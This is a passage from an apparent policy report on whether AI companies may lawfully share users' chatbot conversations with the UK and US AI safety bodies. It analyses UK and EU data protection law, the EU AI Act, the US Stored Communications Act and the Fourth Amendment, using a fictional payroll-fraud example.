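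The main weakness of voluntary agreements is that each company decides how much to share. Stein and colleagues noted that this could skew the evidence towards the companies with the best relationships with government. A provider with weak fraud controls could decline to take part. Legislation could cover every company, and it has precedents. The EU's AI Act requires some reporting after release, and Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the Office for National Statistics to require data from businesses. Stein and colleagues added that compulsory reporting works only if a government knows enough to ask for the right data. A government could learn what to ask for through voluntary agreements, which is a good argument for starting with them and legislating later.

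In July Narayan defended the voluntary system but said legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. Britain has not committed to compulsory testing.

A British law probably would not have secured AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but Anthropic had released this one only to a group of American organisations. Logs are different because a provider with British users already does business in the country. A law requiring access to those users' conversations would be easier to enforce than one covering an unreleased American model, but it would interfere far more with the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong.

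## When UK and EU data protection law allows logs to be shared

A provider that wants to share conversations with AISI must still comply with data protection law. Suppose AISI asks a provider for 100,000 conversations that its classifier flagged for fraud in November. AISI doesn't want names, email addresses or IP addresses, but it wants a random code for each account so that researchers can see when one person has made the same request twelve times. The batch includes the Marlow Freight conversation.

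If all the users are in the UK, the provider can probably agree to a carefully drafted version of this request, but it doesn't have to. If some of them are in the EU, the legal case for agreeing is weaker. The main British rules are in the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. Parliament amended both in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

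### Are the conversations personal data?

Pseudonymised logs, in which a code replaces each person's identity, are personal data for the provider, which can match each code to an account. AISI can't do that, so it is less clear whether the logs are still personal data once AISI has them.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español about whether they should receive compensation. It passed some of the comments, pseudonymised, to the auditing firm Deloitte. Several of these people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that the SRB had never told them their data would go to a third party.

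The Court of Justice of the European Union held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data "in all cases and for every person", according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). A comment could be personal data for the SRB but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte had no realistic way to find out who wrote it. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), from Data Protection Report, explains that the test covers every means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use. The court sent the case back to the General Court, the EU's lower court, without making a final decision about Deloitte.

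The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same words.

Other parts of the judgment are less helpful to a company that wants to share data. The court held that a personal opinion is so closely linked to its author that it necessarily relates to that person, and people type many opinions into chatbots. It also held that the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could. A provider therefore keeps its own duties to users even if AISI could never identify them.

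Whether AISI could identify anyone depends partly on what the text reveals and partly on AISI's legal options. In *Breyer v Germany* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a visitor's changing IP address was personal data for a website operator if the operator had a legal way to obtain the visitor's name, for example by going to the authorities after a cyber attack. AISI could similarly take a suspicious conversation to the police, who could seek the user's name from the provider with a court order.

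Section 171 of the Data Protection Act makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it. Under *Breyer*, a method of identification that the law prohibits doesn't count as reasonably likely to be used, which is a reason to treat the 100,000 conversations as anonymous. But section 171 includes a defence for preventing or detecting crime, which is when AISI would have most reason to identify someone. It would be safer for AISI to assume that the conversations are still personal data when it receives them.

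British courts may take *EDPS v SRB* into account but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. *Breyer* carries more weight because it predates Brexit.

### The provider's lawful basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the lawful bases listed in Article 6 of the UK GDPR, and the provider might consider four of them.

| Lawful basis | What the provider needs | Fit with AISI's request |
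| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal obligation | A law or order that requires disclosure | None: AISI has no power to demand the data |
| Legitimate interests | A genuine interest that the users' own interests don't outweigh | Possible, but hard to justify for so many people |
| Recognised legitimate interest: request from a public body | A valid request, and a disclosure limited to what it asks for | Good |
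| Recognised legitimate interest: crime | A disclosure necessary to detect, investigate or prevent crime | Better for single cases |

Under ordinary legitimate interests, the provider would have to weigh the research against its effect on users. It could reasonably argue that the research is useful, because AISI's findings could improve its fraud filter. But in the invented example where one fraud flag in 11 was right, about 91,000 of these 100,000 conversations would come from people who weren't attempting fraud. These people probably wouldn't expect a government department to read what they wrote.

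The 2025 Act introduced a simpler option, recognised legitimate interests, which has been available since 5 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*. Parliament approved a short list of purposes in advance, so a company that relies on one of them doesn't have to weigh it against the interests of the people whose data it shares. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest Basis* lists the five purposes: answering requests from bodies that perform public functions, national security and defence, emergencies, crime, and protecting children or vulnerable adults.

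Under Annex 1 of the UK GDPR, a public body such as AISI must state in its request that it needs the data for a public task or official function that has a basis in law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, tells companies that they can rely on that statement. Under the ICO's *Public task disclosure response condition*, the provider doesn't have to establish that AISI needs 100,000 conversations, or even know which task they are for. This makes it easy for a company to cooperate, but it also means that nobody outside AISI has to test its reasons before the company shares the data.

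The provider can still refuse, and doesn't have to explain why. The ICO acknowledges that refusing may be difficult when one side has more power, and its *Recognised legitimate interest* (2026) guidance tells public bodies not to exploit that imbalance. A company that hopes to win government contracts may feel less free to refuse than the guidance suggests.

The crime condition covers fraud, and it would suit a provider that wanted to report a single conversation about a live payroll scam to the police. The ICO's *Crime condition* requires the use of personal data to be "more than just useful", targeted and proportionate. That standard would be hard to meet for a large research sample made up mostly of false alarms.

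### A new purpose

People typed these conversations to get answers, and the provider kept them to run its service, so giving them to AISI is a new purpose. The purpose limitation rule requires a new purpose to be compatible with the original one. The provider must satisfy this rule as well as have a lawful basis.

The provider could rely on research. Article 8A of the UK GDPR treats reuse for scientific research as compatible, without a separate assessment, if appropriate safeguards are in place (Privacy Laws & Business, 2026). Alternatively, the provider could rely on AISI's request. Under the ICO's *Public task disclosure response compatibility condition*, AISI's letter must then also state that it needs the data to safeguard one of the public interests listed in Article 23. These include public security and the prevention of crime, so AISI should easily find one that applies.

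Both routes are narrower if the provider originally relied on users' consent. The ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse* shows in a table that research then no longer automatically counts as a compatible reuse. The provider could still answer AISI's request, but only if it couldn't reasonably be expected to ask for consent again. A company that has its users' email addresses would find that hard to argue. Most providers probably don't rely on consent to run an ordinary chat service, but some may for optional features.

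### How many conversations AISI needs

The provider can send AISI only what it asked for. The ICO gives the example of a public authority that asks a company whether an employee was at work on certain days. The company can send the clocking-in records for those days, but not for the whole year or for everyone else in the office. If AISI asks for flagged conversations from November, the provider shouldn't attach each user's full chat history. It should also remove the name of Marlow Freight's head of payroll, which AISI doesn't need.

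AISI has to justify the number of conversations it requests, because the ICO forbids public bodies to request data just in case it proves useful. For some research questions, 100,000 conversations would be far too many. If about 9% of the flags are right, a random sample of 1,000 flagged conversations would usually estimate that share to within two percentage points, and reading another 99,000 would make the estimate only slightly more precise.

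Finding new methods of fraud takes a larger sample than measuring false alarms. If one flagged conversation in 10,000 used a trick that no expert had thought of, a sample of 1,000 would have about a one in ten chance of containing an example, while a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten. AISI could reasonably begin with 1,000 conversations to measure false alarms, and ask for more only if it could explain what the smaller sample was likely to miss.

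### Health, belief and suspected crime

Some of the conversations will contain special category data, which includes information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A user who asks whether a message from a bank is genuine might add that she has been too depressed to open her post. Article 9 of the UK GDPR prohibits using such data unless a specific condition applies. The provider can't know which of the 100,000 conversations contain it without searching them all, so it would be sensible to treat the whole batch as sensitive.

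Article 10 has a separate rule for criminal-offence data, which the ICO says includes suspicions and allegations as well as convictions. A fraud score of 0.91 on a particular account is arguably a suspicion, even though no person has looked at it. Information about victims and witnesses isn't criminal-offence data, but the ICO advises extra care with it because a leak could expose those people to further crime or intimidation.

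Schedule 1 of the Data Protection Act has a research condition that can satisfy both articles. The research must be necessary, be in the public interest and follow the UK GDPR's safeguards for research. One of these, in Article 84C, rules out using the data to make decisions about a particular person, except in approved medical research. Under this condition, AISI could use the Marlow Freight conversation to describe how people get round a refusal, but not to decide whether the user should lose his account.

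Schedule 1 also has a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which allows decisions about individuals. It requires a substantial public interest and applies only where asking for consent would prejudice that work. Asking one suspected fraudster for consent could plausibly do so, but asking thousands of people who have done nothing wrong is much less likely to.

### Telling users, and the exemption for crime

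The provider must tell users why it uses their data and who receives it. A company that relies on a recognised legitimate interest must also specify which one, according to Hunton, and users have a right to object. For research, the 2025 Act relaxed the duty to tell people about a new use of their data where telling them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A provider that can email every user would have difficulty showing that either condition applies.

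AISI has a separate duty to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. It would not know whom to contact, so it would most likely rely on a public notice on its website and the provider's own notice.

The best-known exception is the crime exemption in Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act. It can lift the duty to inform people, their rights to see their data, have it deleted or object to its use, and the purpose limitation rule. It applies only as far as complying with those rules would be likely to prejudice preventing or detecting crime or catching offenders. In *R (Lord) v Home Secretary* (2003), a case about the older Data Protection Act 1998, the High Court read "likely" as requiring a very significant and weighty chance of harm. The ICO says that organisations using the exemption still need a lawful basis.

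The exemption would help in a live investigation, where an email to the suspect could lead him to destroy evidence. It would help much less with AISI's request. If the provider gave a general notice that it shares samples of flagged conversations with government researchers, no individual fraudster would learn from it that his own had been shared. Fraudsters as a group might become more careful, but the provider would need evidence of that, and many companies already announce that they scan for abuse.

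### AISI's legal basis, and what changes if police get involved

AISI needs its own lawful basis to hold the conversations. A public authority can't use recognised legitimate interests for its official work, so AISI would have to rely on the public-task basis in Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest and official functions. Under section 8 of the Data Protection Act, these include the functions of a government department.

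AISI has used this basis before for a much less sensitive purpose, keeping job applications. Its *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) cites Article 6(1)(e) and section 8. DSIT was the legally responsible organisation at the time, and the Cabinet Office has presumably taken over that role along with AISI.

AISI's weak point is that no statute sets out its task. The ICO accepts tasks based on common law, as long as the law's application is clear and foreseeable. A department can plausibly argue that studying a risk to the public is part of its ordinary work, but it is harder to argue that chatbot users could have foreseen that this work would include reading their conversations. A short Act of Parliament defining AISI's research function would strengthen its position considerably, even if the Act gave AISI no power to demand anything.

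Police work comes under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act, which has separate rules for law enforcement. Officers must, for example, distinguish suspects from victims and witnesses as far as possible. Part 3 applies to "competent authorities", which under Schedule 7 include ministerial government departments. If AISI began examining the conversations to catch offenders, Part 3 could therefore apply to it, even though it is a research body.

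AISI could tell the police about a new fraud script without these difficulties, as long as its description didn't identify anyone. Passing on an actual conversation would be a new disclosure of personal data for a new purpose. It could still be lawful, because the ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* allows organisations to reuse data when necessary to prevent or report crime. But AISI would need to justify passing on each conversation, and it could no longer rely on the research condition for sensitive data.

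Users could also fairly complain if the provider had told them only about research. AISI and the provider would do better to decide, before any data is shared, whether and in what circumstances AISI may report individuals, and to explain this in the notice to users.

Such an arrangement might eventually be tested under looser rules. In July 2026 the ICO proposed a "sandbox" that would give innovators time-limited flexibility from parts of data protection law, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The sandbox would require a change in the law, and it might not cover a government body studying crime, because the ICO described it as a scheme for innovators.

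### The same request for statistics

AISI could instead ask how many conversations the provider flagged for fraud each month, broken down by type (such as payroll emails, fake investments and romance scams), with no figure below 50. This would make most of the legal questions much easier to answer.

| Question | 100,000 conversations | Monthly counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it personal data for AISI? | Probably | No, if the groups are large enough |
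| Does the provider need a lawful basis? | Yes, to disclose them | Only to do the counting |
| Is the purpose compatible? | Yes, as research or through AISI's request | Yes, as statistics, unless the provider relied on consent |
| Does sensitive data need a special condition? | Yes, for both organisations | Only for the provider's counting |
| Must users know about AISI? | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No, but the provider should mention statistical use |
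| Does AISI need a public-task basis? | Yes | No |
| Can AISI tell the police? | Only with a fresh justification | Yes |

The provider still has to process personal data to produce the counts, but if it already runs a lawful fraud classifier, adding up the results is a small further step. The ICO expressly allows a company to answer a public body's request with anonymous information if that is enough. A provider that received AISI's letter would be wise to offer statistics first, then ask AISI which of its questions remain unanswered.

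Somebody would still have to read conversations to check whether the flags were right. The provider's staff could read a sample and report the error rate, which would keep the transcripts inside the company but require AISI to trust the staff's judgement.

### When some of the users are in the EU

The EU GDPR applies to any conversations in the batch from people in France or Ireland. The provider's main difficulty is finding a lawful basis for sharing them, because the EU has no equivalent of Britain's recognised legitimate interests. Sending the data to Britain is less of an obstacle, because the European Commission recognises Britain's data protection as adequate.

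The provider would have to fall back on ordinary legitimate interests, which the Court of Justice has interpreted strictly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that a private company such as Meta can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest of its own in sharing information with law enforcement agencies to prevent, detect and prosecute crime, because that aim is unrelated to its commercial activity. The company could share the data if a law required it to. A recital in the GDPR's explanatory introduction does treat reporting possible crimes as a legitimate interest, but it refers to individual cases and to several cases connected with the same crime.

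AISI isn't a law enforcement agency, and a provider has a commercial interest in improving its fraud filter. These differences might distinguish AISI's request from the Facebook case, but a careful lawyer would hesitate to send tens of thousands of conversations on that basis. For health data, the EU's research condition also depends on EU or national law, so whether the data can be shared could vary by country. AISI could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting its request to users in the UK.

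In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Under the proposal, data would not have counted as personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. The Commission said the change took account of the Court of Justice's case law, but the EU's data protection authorities objected. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

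The member states largely sided with the authorities. A draft dated 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. On 21 October the Council, which represents national governments, agreed a position that keeps the existing definition and would add standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position. A draft from Parliament's civil liberties committee would delete several of the proposed relaxations of the GDPR, according to Tar's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* (2026).

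Even under the Commission's definition, the provider would still have needed a lawful basis to send the conversations. It can always match the codes to its own accounts, so the conversations would have remained personal data for the provider.

### What the EU AI Act adds

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has a legal power to demand information from AI companies. The EU's AI Act gives it this power over providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The EU passed a law this year to simplify the AI Act, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes that law as keeping the main provisions.

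Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider is complying. The Commission must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A provider that refuses, or gives a misleading answer, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

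Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to judge compliance when the information it has obtained isn't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

Neither article mentions users' conversations. Article 92 is about access to models, so it is unlikely to give the Commission access to stored chats. "Any additional information" in Article 91 is broad enough to cover some chats, if they are necessary to check compliance. For example, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the Commission suspected that a company had concealed one, it could make a good case for seeing the conversations involved. A demand for 100,000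 chats to learn about payroll fraud would be hard to justify, because that is research into crime and not a check on whether the provider has obeyed the Act.

Article 78 would restrict how the Commission handled any conversations it obtained. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The confidentiality rule does not override duties to provide information under the criminal law of EU countries, so the police might still obtain a conversation.

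Article 78 also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality agreement with it. AISI isn't a regulator, so it probably couldn't obtain the conversations from the Commission either.

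## When US law allows a company to hand over logs voluntarily

If US CAISI asked a provider for the same 100,000 flagged conversations, the provider could send monthly counts without much legal risk. It probably couldn't send the conversations, even with names removed, unless the users had agreed. The main obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which limits what communications and computing companies may disclose about their customers. The Constitution is a second obstacle if US CAISI helps decide what the company looks for.

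### Does the Act cover chatbots?

For most of American history, people kept private papers at home or at work, where the government generally needed a warrant to seize them. Email moved many of those papers onto companies' computers. The D.C. Court of Appeals' *Meta Platforms v. DC* (2023) describes the Stored Communications Act as Congress's attempt to fill the gap this left in the Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches.

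The Stored Communications Act covers two kinds of service. An electronic communication service, such as email, lets its users send and receive messages. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing. Congress wrote these definitions decades before today's chatbots, and lawyers still disagree about how well the definitions fit them.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that AI providers belong in one or both categories. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that the data a browser and a website send each other are electronic communications, even though no person is at the other end. Some courts have also treated search queries as "contents". On this view, the request for a payroll email and the finished email are both contents. Pell and Salgado (2026) reach a similar conclusion from the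 Act's legislative history in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*. They say that a prompt counts as contents "even if there is no second party or communicant" (quoted in Pfefferkorn, 2026).

A federal agent relied on the Act when applying for a warrant for ChatGPT records in 2025, which suggests that the government thinks the Act covers them. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant.

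The main doubt is whether the Act protects chats that providers use for training. For a remote computing service, the ban on disclosure applies only to content that the company holds solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorised to use for other services. A provider that trains its models on users' chats arguably doesn't meet those conditions. In July 2024 a California appeals court took a similar view of Snap and Meta, which use customers' content for their own business purposes. MLex (2025) reported that the US Chamber of Commerce told the California Supreme Court the decision "eliminates privacy protections" for billions of users. If other courts adopted the appeals court's reasoning, ordinary users might lose the Act's protection while business customers whose contracts forbid training might keep it.

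The rule for electronic communication services has a different gap, because it may not protect a chat history that a user keeps for months. It protects messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage during transmission or storage for backup.

Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a conference panel where lawyers thought many chatbots probably fall into both categories, but accepted that a court could decide otherwise because the definitions are outdated. Pell and Salgado want Congress to write a modern definition of "processing services". In the meantime, a careful provider will assume the Act applies, because users can sue over a knowing violation.

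### What the Act forbids and permits

Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code, which FindLaw publishes in full, sets the rules on voluntary disclosure. A provider may not knowingly disclose content to anyone. The ban on disclosing account data covers only disclosures to US government bodies. Under this Act alone, a provider may give a user's IP address to an advertiser but not to US CAISI.

Both bans have exceptions. All of them permit disclosure without requiring it.

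| Exception | Content | Account data | Use to a safety body |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | The clearest route to transcripts |
| Necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property | Yes | Yes | Mostly attacks on the provider itself |
| Emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | To a US government body | To a US government body | Rare, and not for fraud |
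| Apparent crime that the provider came across inadvertently | To a law enforcement agency | No separate exception | None |
| Report of child sexual abuse material | To the national clearing house | To the national clearing house | None |
| Recipient outside US government | No exception | Yes | Account data for AISI |
| Order from a foreign government that has an agreement with the US | Yes | Yes | None: AISI can't issue one |

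Consent can come from the person who wrote the message. Technology companies usually try to obtain it through their privacy policies, but *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. The payroll fraudster, or a genuine security trainer, would learn very little about government research from a sentence about sharing data "with authorities". A separate request that named US CAISI and let users refuse would be much safer legally.

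The subscriber to a remote computing service can also consent to disclosure. If Marlow Freight paid for its employees' chatbot accounts, the firm could arguably agree to share their conversations without asking each of them. That might give researchers a useful sample of scam emails employees pasted in to check, but few conversations with the scammers.

The exception for a provider's own rights fits cases where the provider is the victim. When Moonshot used thousands of accounts to pass its customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic could argue that reporting the accounts protected its property. Payroll fraud mainly harms Marlow Freight and its staff rather than the provider. The Act requires the disclosure to be "necessarily incident" to running the service or protecting the company. Sharing the conversations to improve a fraud filter probably wouldn't qualify, because a provider can usually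 improve a filter without sending 100,000 chats to the government.

A provider can disclose communications relating to an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay. A message describing an attack planned for tomorrow could qualify, but a request for a payroll email would not, because the exception does not cover financial loss of any size.

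Christakis points out that Congress designed this exception for email and messaging, and that companies now apply it to intimate conversations that are hard to interpret. The public has little information about how they do this. The Attorney General must give Congress yearly figures on emergency disclosures, but only those made to the Justice Department, so the figures would leave out a disclosure to a city police force or to US CAISI in the Commerce Department.

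The exception for crimes discovered inadvertently is even less useful for research. It only allows disclosure to law enforcement agencies, and US CAISI isn't one. A provider that runs a fraud classifier would also struggle to argue that it discovered the fraud inadvertently.

### Could a provider consent on its own behalf?

One reading of the Act would make the ban on disclosing content almost meaningless for chatbots. The Act also lets an "addressee or intended recipient" consent to disclosure. When someone emails a friend through Gmail, the friend is the recipient and Google carries the message. But a prompt typed into ChatGPT goes only to OpenAI's own system, so OpenAI could claim to be the recipient of the prompt and the author of the answer, and consent to the disclosure of both.

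This argument has some support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, the Act doesn't apply to government access to records held by a party to the communication. Christakis describes the chatbot provider as "itself one party to the talk", though in a discussion of encryption, not of this exception. The comparison with websites helps to bring chatbots within the Act, but it also makes it easier to see the company as a party.

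The wording on remote computing services, by contrast, suggests that the company is not the intended recipient. It protects material that a customer sends in for processing and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which describes a chatbot's answer well. Every company that processes data receives it first, so if receipt alone made a company the intended recipient, the protection would cover almost nothing. Pell and Salgado describe a prompt as something a user uploads for processing, which also fits a provider that works for the user better than one that takes part in a conversation.

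A court would probably be reluctant to let a company waive its users' protection whenever it liked. Providers also have a reason not to claim that they are ordinary parties to their users' chats. OpenAI's policy, as Pfefferkorn notes, is to give police a user's content only in response to a warrant or equivalent, and making that claim would weaken the legal argument that investigators need a warrant.

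### Why AISI could receive account data that US CAISI can't

The Act defines a "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States, or of a state or one of its political subdivisions (OpenJurist, *18 USC 2711*). Another section of Title 18 describes departments and agencies as parts of the US government (CustomsMobile, *Department and agency defined*). Neither definition includes a British or Canadian body.

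The Act therefore treats AISI like any other outside party. A US provider could legally give it the time, IP address and account name attached to the Marlow Freight conversation under the Act, but not the conversation itself. If the user was in Britain, the provider would still have to comply with UK data protection law.

The same definition makes foreign bodies worse off in an emergency. If a provider found a credible threat to kill someone in Leeds, the Act's emergency exception would let it send the conversation to the FBI but, as worded, not directly to AISI or the local police. The provider would need another exception or would have to rely on the FBI to pass on the warning.

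A U.S. House of Representatives committee report supported a bill to stop agencies from making "an end-run around the protections of the Fourth Amendment" by obtaining account data through intermediaries. The same objection would apply if a provider gave AISI account data on the understanding that AISI would share it with US CAISI. The provider could hardly claim to have disclosed the data only to a foreign body.

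### Statistics, summaries and transcripts without names

A total such as "12,000 conversations flagged for fraud in November" doesn't disclose what anyone wrote and isn't a record about a particular customer. The Act therefore probably allows a provider to give it to US CAISI, though a count small enough to identify one user could be a problem.

Removing names helps less under US law than under UK or EU law, because the Stored Communications Act protects the contents of a communication even if the reader can't tell who wrote it. Contents include any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a message, so the ban could cover a one-paragraph summary of the Marlow Freight conversation as well as the transcript.

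A description of several hundred similar conversations is harder to classify, because it reveals something about what users wrote without revealing what any one of them wrote. Most lawyers would probably treat a sufficiently general description as a statistic. Including a quotation from one chat would change that, because the provider would then be disclosing part of an actual message.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish detailed accounts of what some banned users asked for. They presumably rely on their terms of service, the exception for protecting the company, or the view that the Act doesn't cover them. Disclosure on those grounds is easier to defend for a dozen serious cases than for a random sample that includes thousands of innocent people.

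### Does the Constitution protect chats?

Even when the Act permits a disclosure, the Fourth Amendment may restrict what the government can do with it. The amendment applies when officials intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. For decades the Supreme Court held that people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. The Court applied this rule to a customer's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a subscriber had dialled in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

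Courts have since limited the rule. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that people can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored by their provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. Those records revealed a great deal about the customer's life, and simply carrying a phone created them.

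Chats are at least as revealing as location records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, gives the examples of asking a chatbot how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. The lawyers on the Perkins Coie panel argued that a stored chat history lets investigators easily look back through a person's thoughts, and that chatbots are becoming as indispensable as phones.

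This last argument is weaker because people choose to type each prompt, whereas a phone reports its location automatically. De Mello Barreto considers it the weakest part of the case for protection, though one that would get stronger as AI became part of ordinary work software. Prompts can also look a lot like searches, and Pennsylvania's highest court has already held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon.

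The strength of a user's claim could also depend on the service. In February 2026 a federal court in Manhattan ruled that a defendant named Heppner couldn't keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. The court said users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly accessible AI platform (quoted in Jones Day, 2026). Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* warns that a privacy policy allowing training or disclosure may defeat a claim of confidentiality. The Perkins Coie panel thought plug-ins could have a similar effect, because more companies would see the data.

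*Heppner* concerned the confidentiality of communications with lawyers, not the Fourth Amendment, and its reasoning is open to criticism. Saiber's *Federal Court Rules Client's AI-Generated Documents Not Privileged* (2026) objects that the same logic would make email non-confidential, since email companies have similar policies. People also protect their chat accounts with passwords and don't normally expect strangers to read their chats.

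In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* reported that federal courts did not appear to have decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories. The argument that they do became stronger in June, when the Supreme Court compared phone location records to emails and documents that users regard as their own in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Courts will probably protect the content of chats, but a subscriber's name or payment details look much more like the unprotected bank records in *Miller*.

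### When a company's search becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If a provider searches its own logs and tells officials what it found, officials may generally repeat that search without a warrant, but not go beyond it. Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* traces this rule to *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said officials may learn only what the private search had already revealed.

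A computer scan of a file may reveal less than a person would learn by opening it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched a user's email attachments to known images of child sexual abuse. No Google employee had looked at the attachments when a government agent opened them without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the agent's search went further than Google's. A California appeals court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same search, as EFF explains.

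Suppose a provider sends US CAISI the Marlow Freight conversation after a classifier has scored it but before any employee has read it. An official who opened it would learn far more than the classifier's score of 0.91, so *Wilson* could apply. If a reviewer had already read the conversation, the official's reading would add much less to what the provider already knew. This rule gives a provider that wants to share a conversation a reason to have its own staff read it first.

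A private search can also become a government search if the company acts as the government's agent. Courts in the Ninth Circuit consider whether officials knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or serve its own purposes.

They applied this test in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022). A money transfer company had warned Yahoo about users selling child sexual abuse material from the Philippines. According to Lexipol's *United States v. Rosenow aka Senta*, Yahoo linked those accounts to more than 100 others, including Rosenow's, and contacted the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. Facebook also searched his accounts. Rosenow argued that both companies had become government agents.

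One of his arguments relied on section 2258A of title 18, which requires providers to report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children any apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but doesn't require them to look for it. The majority rejected his argument and upheld his conviction. In a passage de Mello Barreto quotes, it said that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The Ninth Circuit (2023) applied the same reasoning to Microsoft, which had to report what it found but was free not to search.

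Judge Susan Graber dissented. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Wrestles with Factors*, she concluded from the companies' user agreements that one of the two had acted as a government agent. Her dissent suggests that a provider should be careful about how it describes its work with the authorities, even in its terms of service.

Two invented cases show how this might apply to US CAISI. In the first, a provider's fraud team notices that several hundred users have requested payroll emails, claiming to be running staff training. The team investigates, closes the accounts and sends US CAISI a general description of the method. The company chose to search for its own reasons, so it is well protected under *Rosenow*. The general description should also fall outside the ban on disclosing content.

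In the second case, US CAISI sends the provider a list of phrases used in payroll scams and asks it to search three months of logs and return every match. The provider had no plans to run such a search and does it only to help. Officials have chosen what to look for, whose conversations to search and what they want back, so a court could easily treat the provider as their agent. US CAISI would then generally need a warrant for any search that invaded users' reasonable expectations of privacy. A warrant covering millions of people who weren't suspected of anything would be difficult to get.

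A research purpose wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the Fourth Amendment also applies to officials who aren't police. Courts have sometimes allowed inspections without an ordinary warrant where legislation set reasonable limits in advance, but Congress has set no such limits for research on AI chats. Asking for a count instead of the matching conversations would reduce the intrusion and avoid most of the difficulty with the Stored Communications Act, but the company would still be searching everyone's chats on the government's behalf.

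Many real collaborations would fall between these two cases. The National Nuclear Security Administration contributed expertise to Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic ran the classifier on its own service. That arrangement is closer to the first case, as long as Anthropic was free to change or abandon the classifier. It would have been much closer to the second if the agency had set the threshold for flagging chats, insisted that the classifier keep running and received every flagged chat.

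This is awkward for a safety body, because closer collaboration would often produce better research. US CAISI may learn of a new fraud from other companies or intelligence agencies, and a provider may not know what to look for until it is told. If CAISI gives only a general warning, the provider still decides whether and how to search. Detailed instructions, regular deadlines and pressure to cooperate make it easier to argue that the provider is searching on the government's behalf.

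If a search requested by US CAISI led police to the payroll fraudster, his lawyer could ask the court to exclude the conversation and the evidence found because of it. This might happen only months later, in a criminal trial. A request from AISI alone would not normally raise this problem, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the US government, but it could if American officials helped design the search or arranged to receive the results.

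## How governments compel disclosure of conversations

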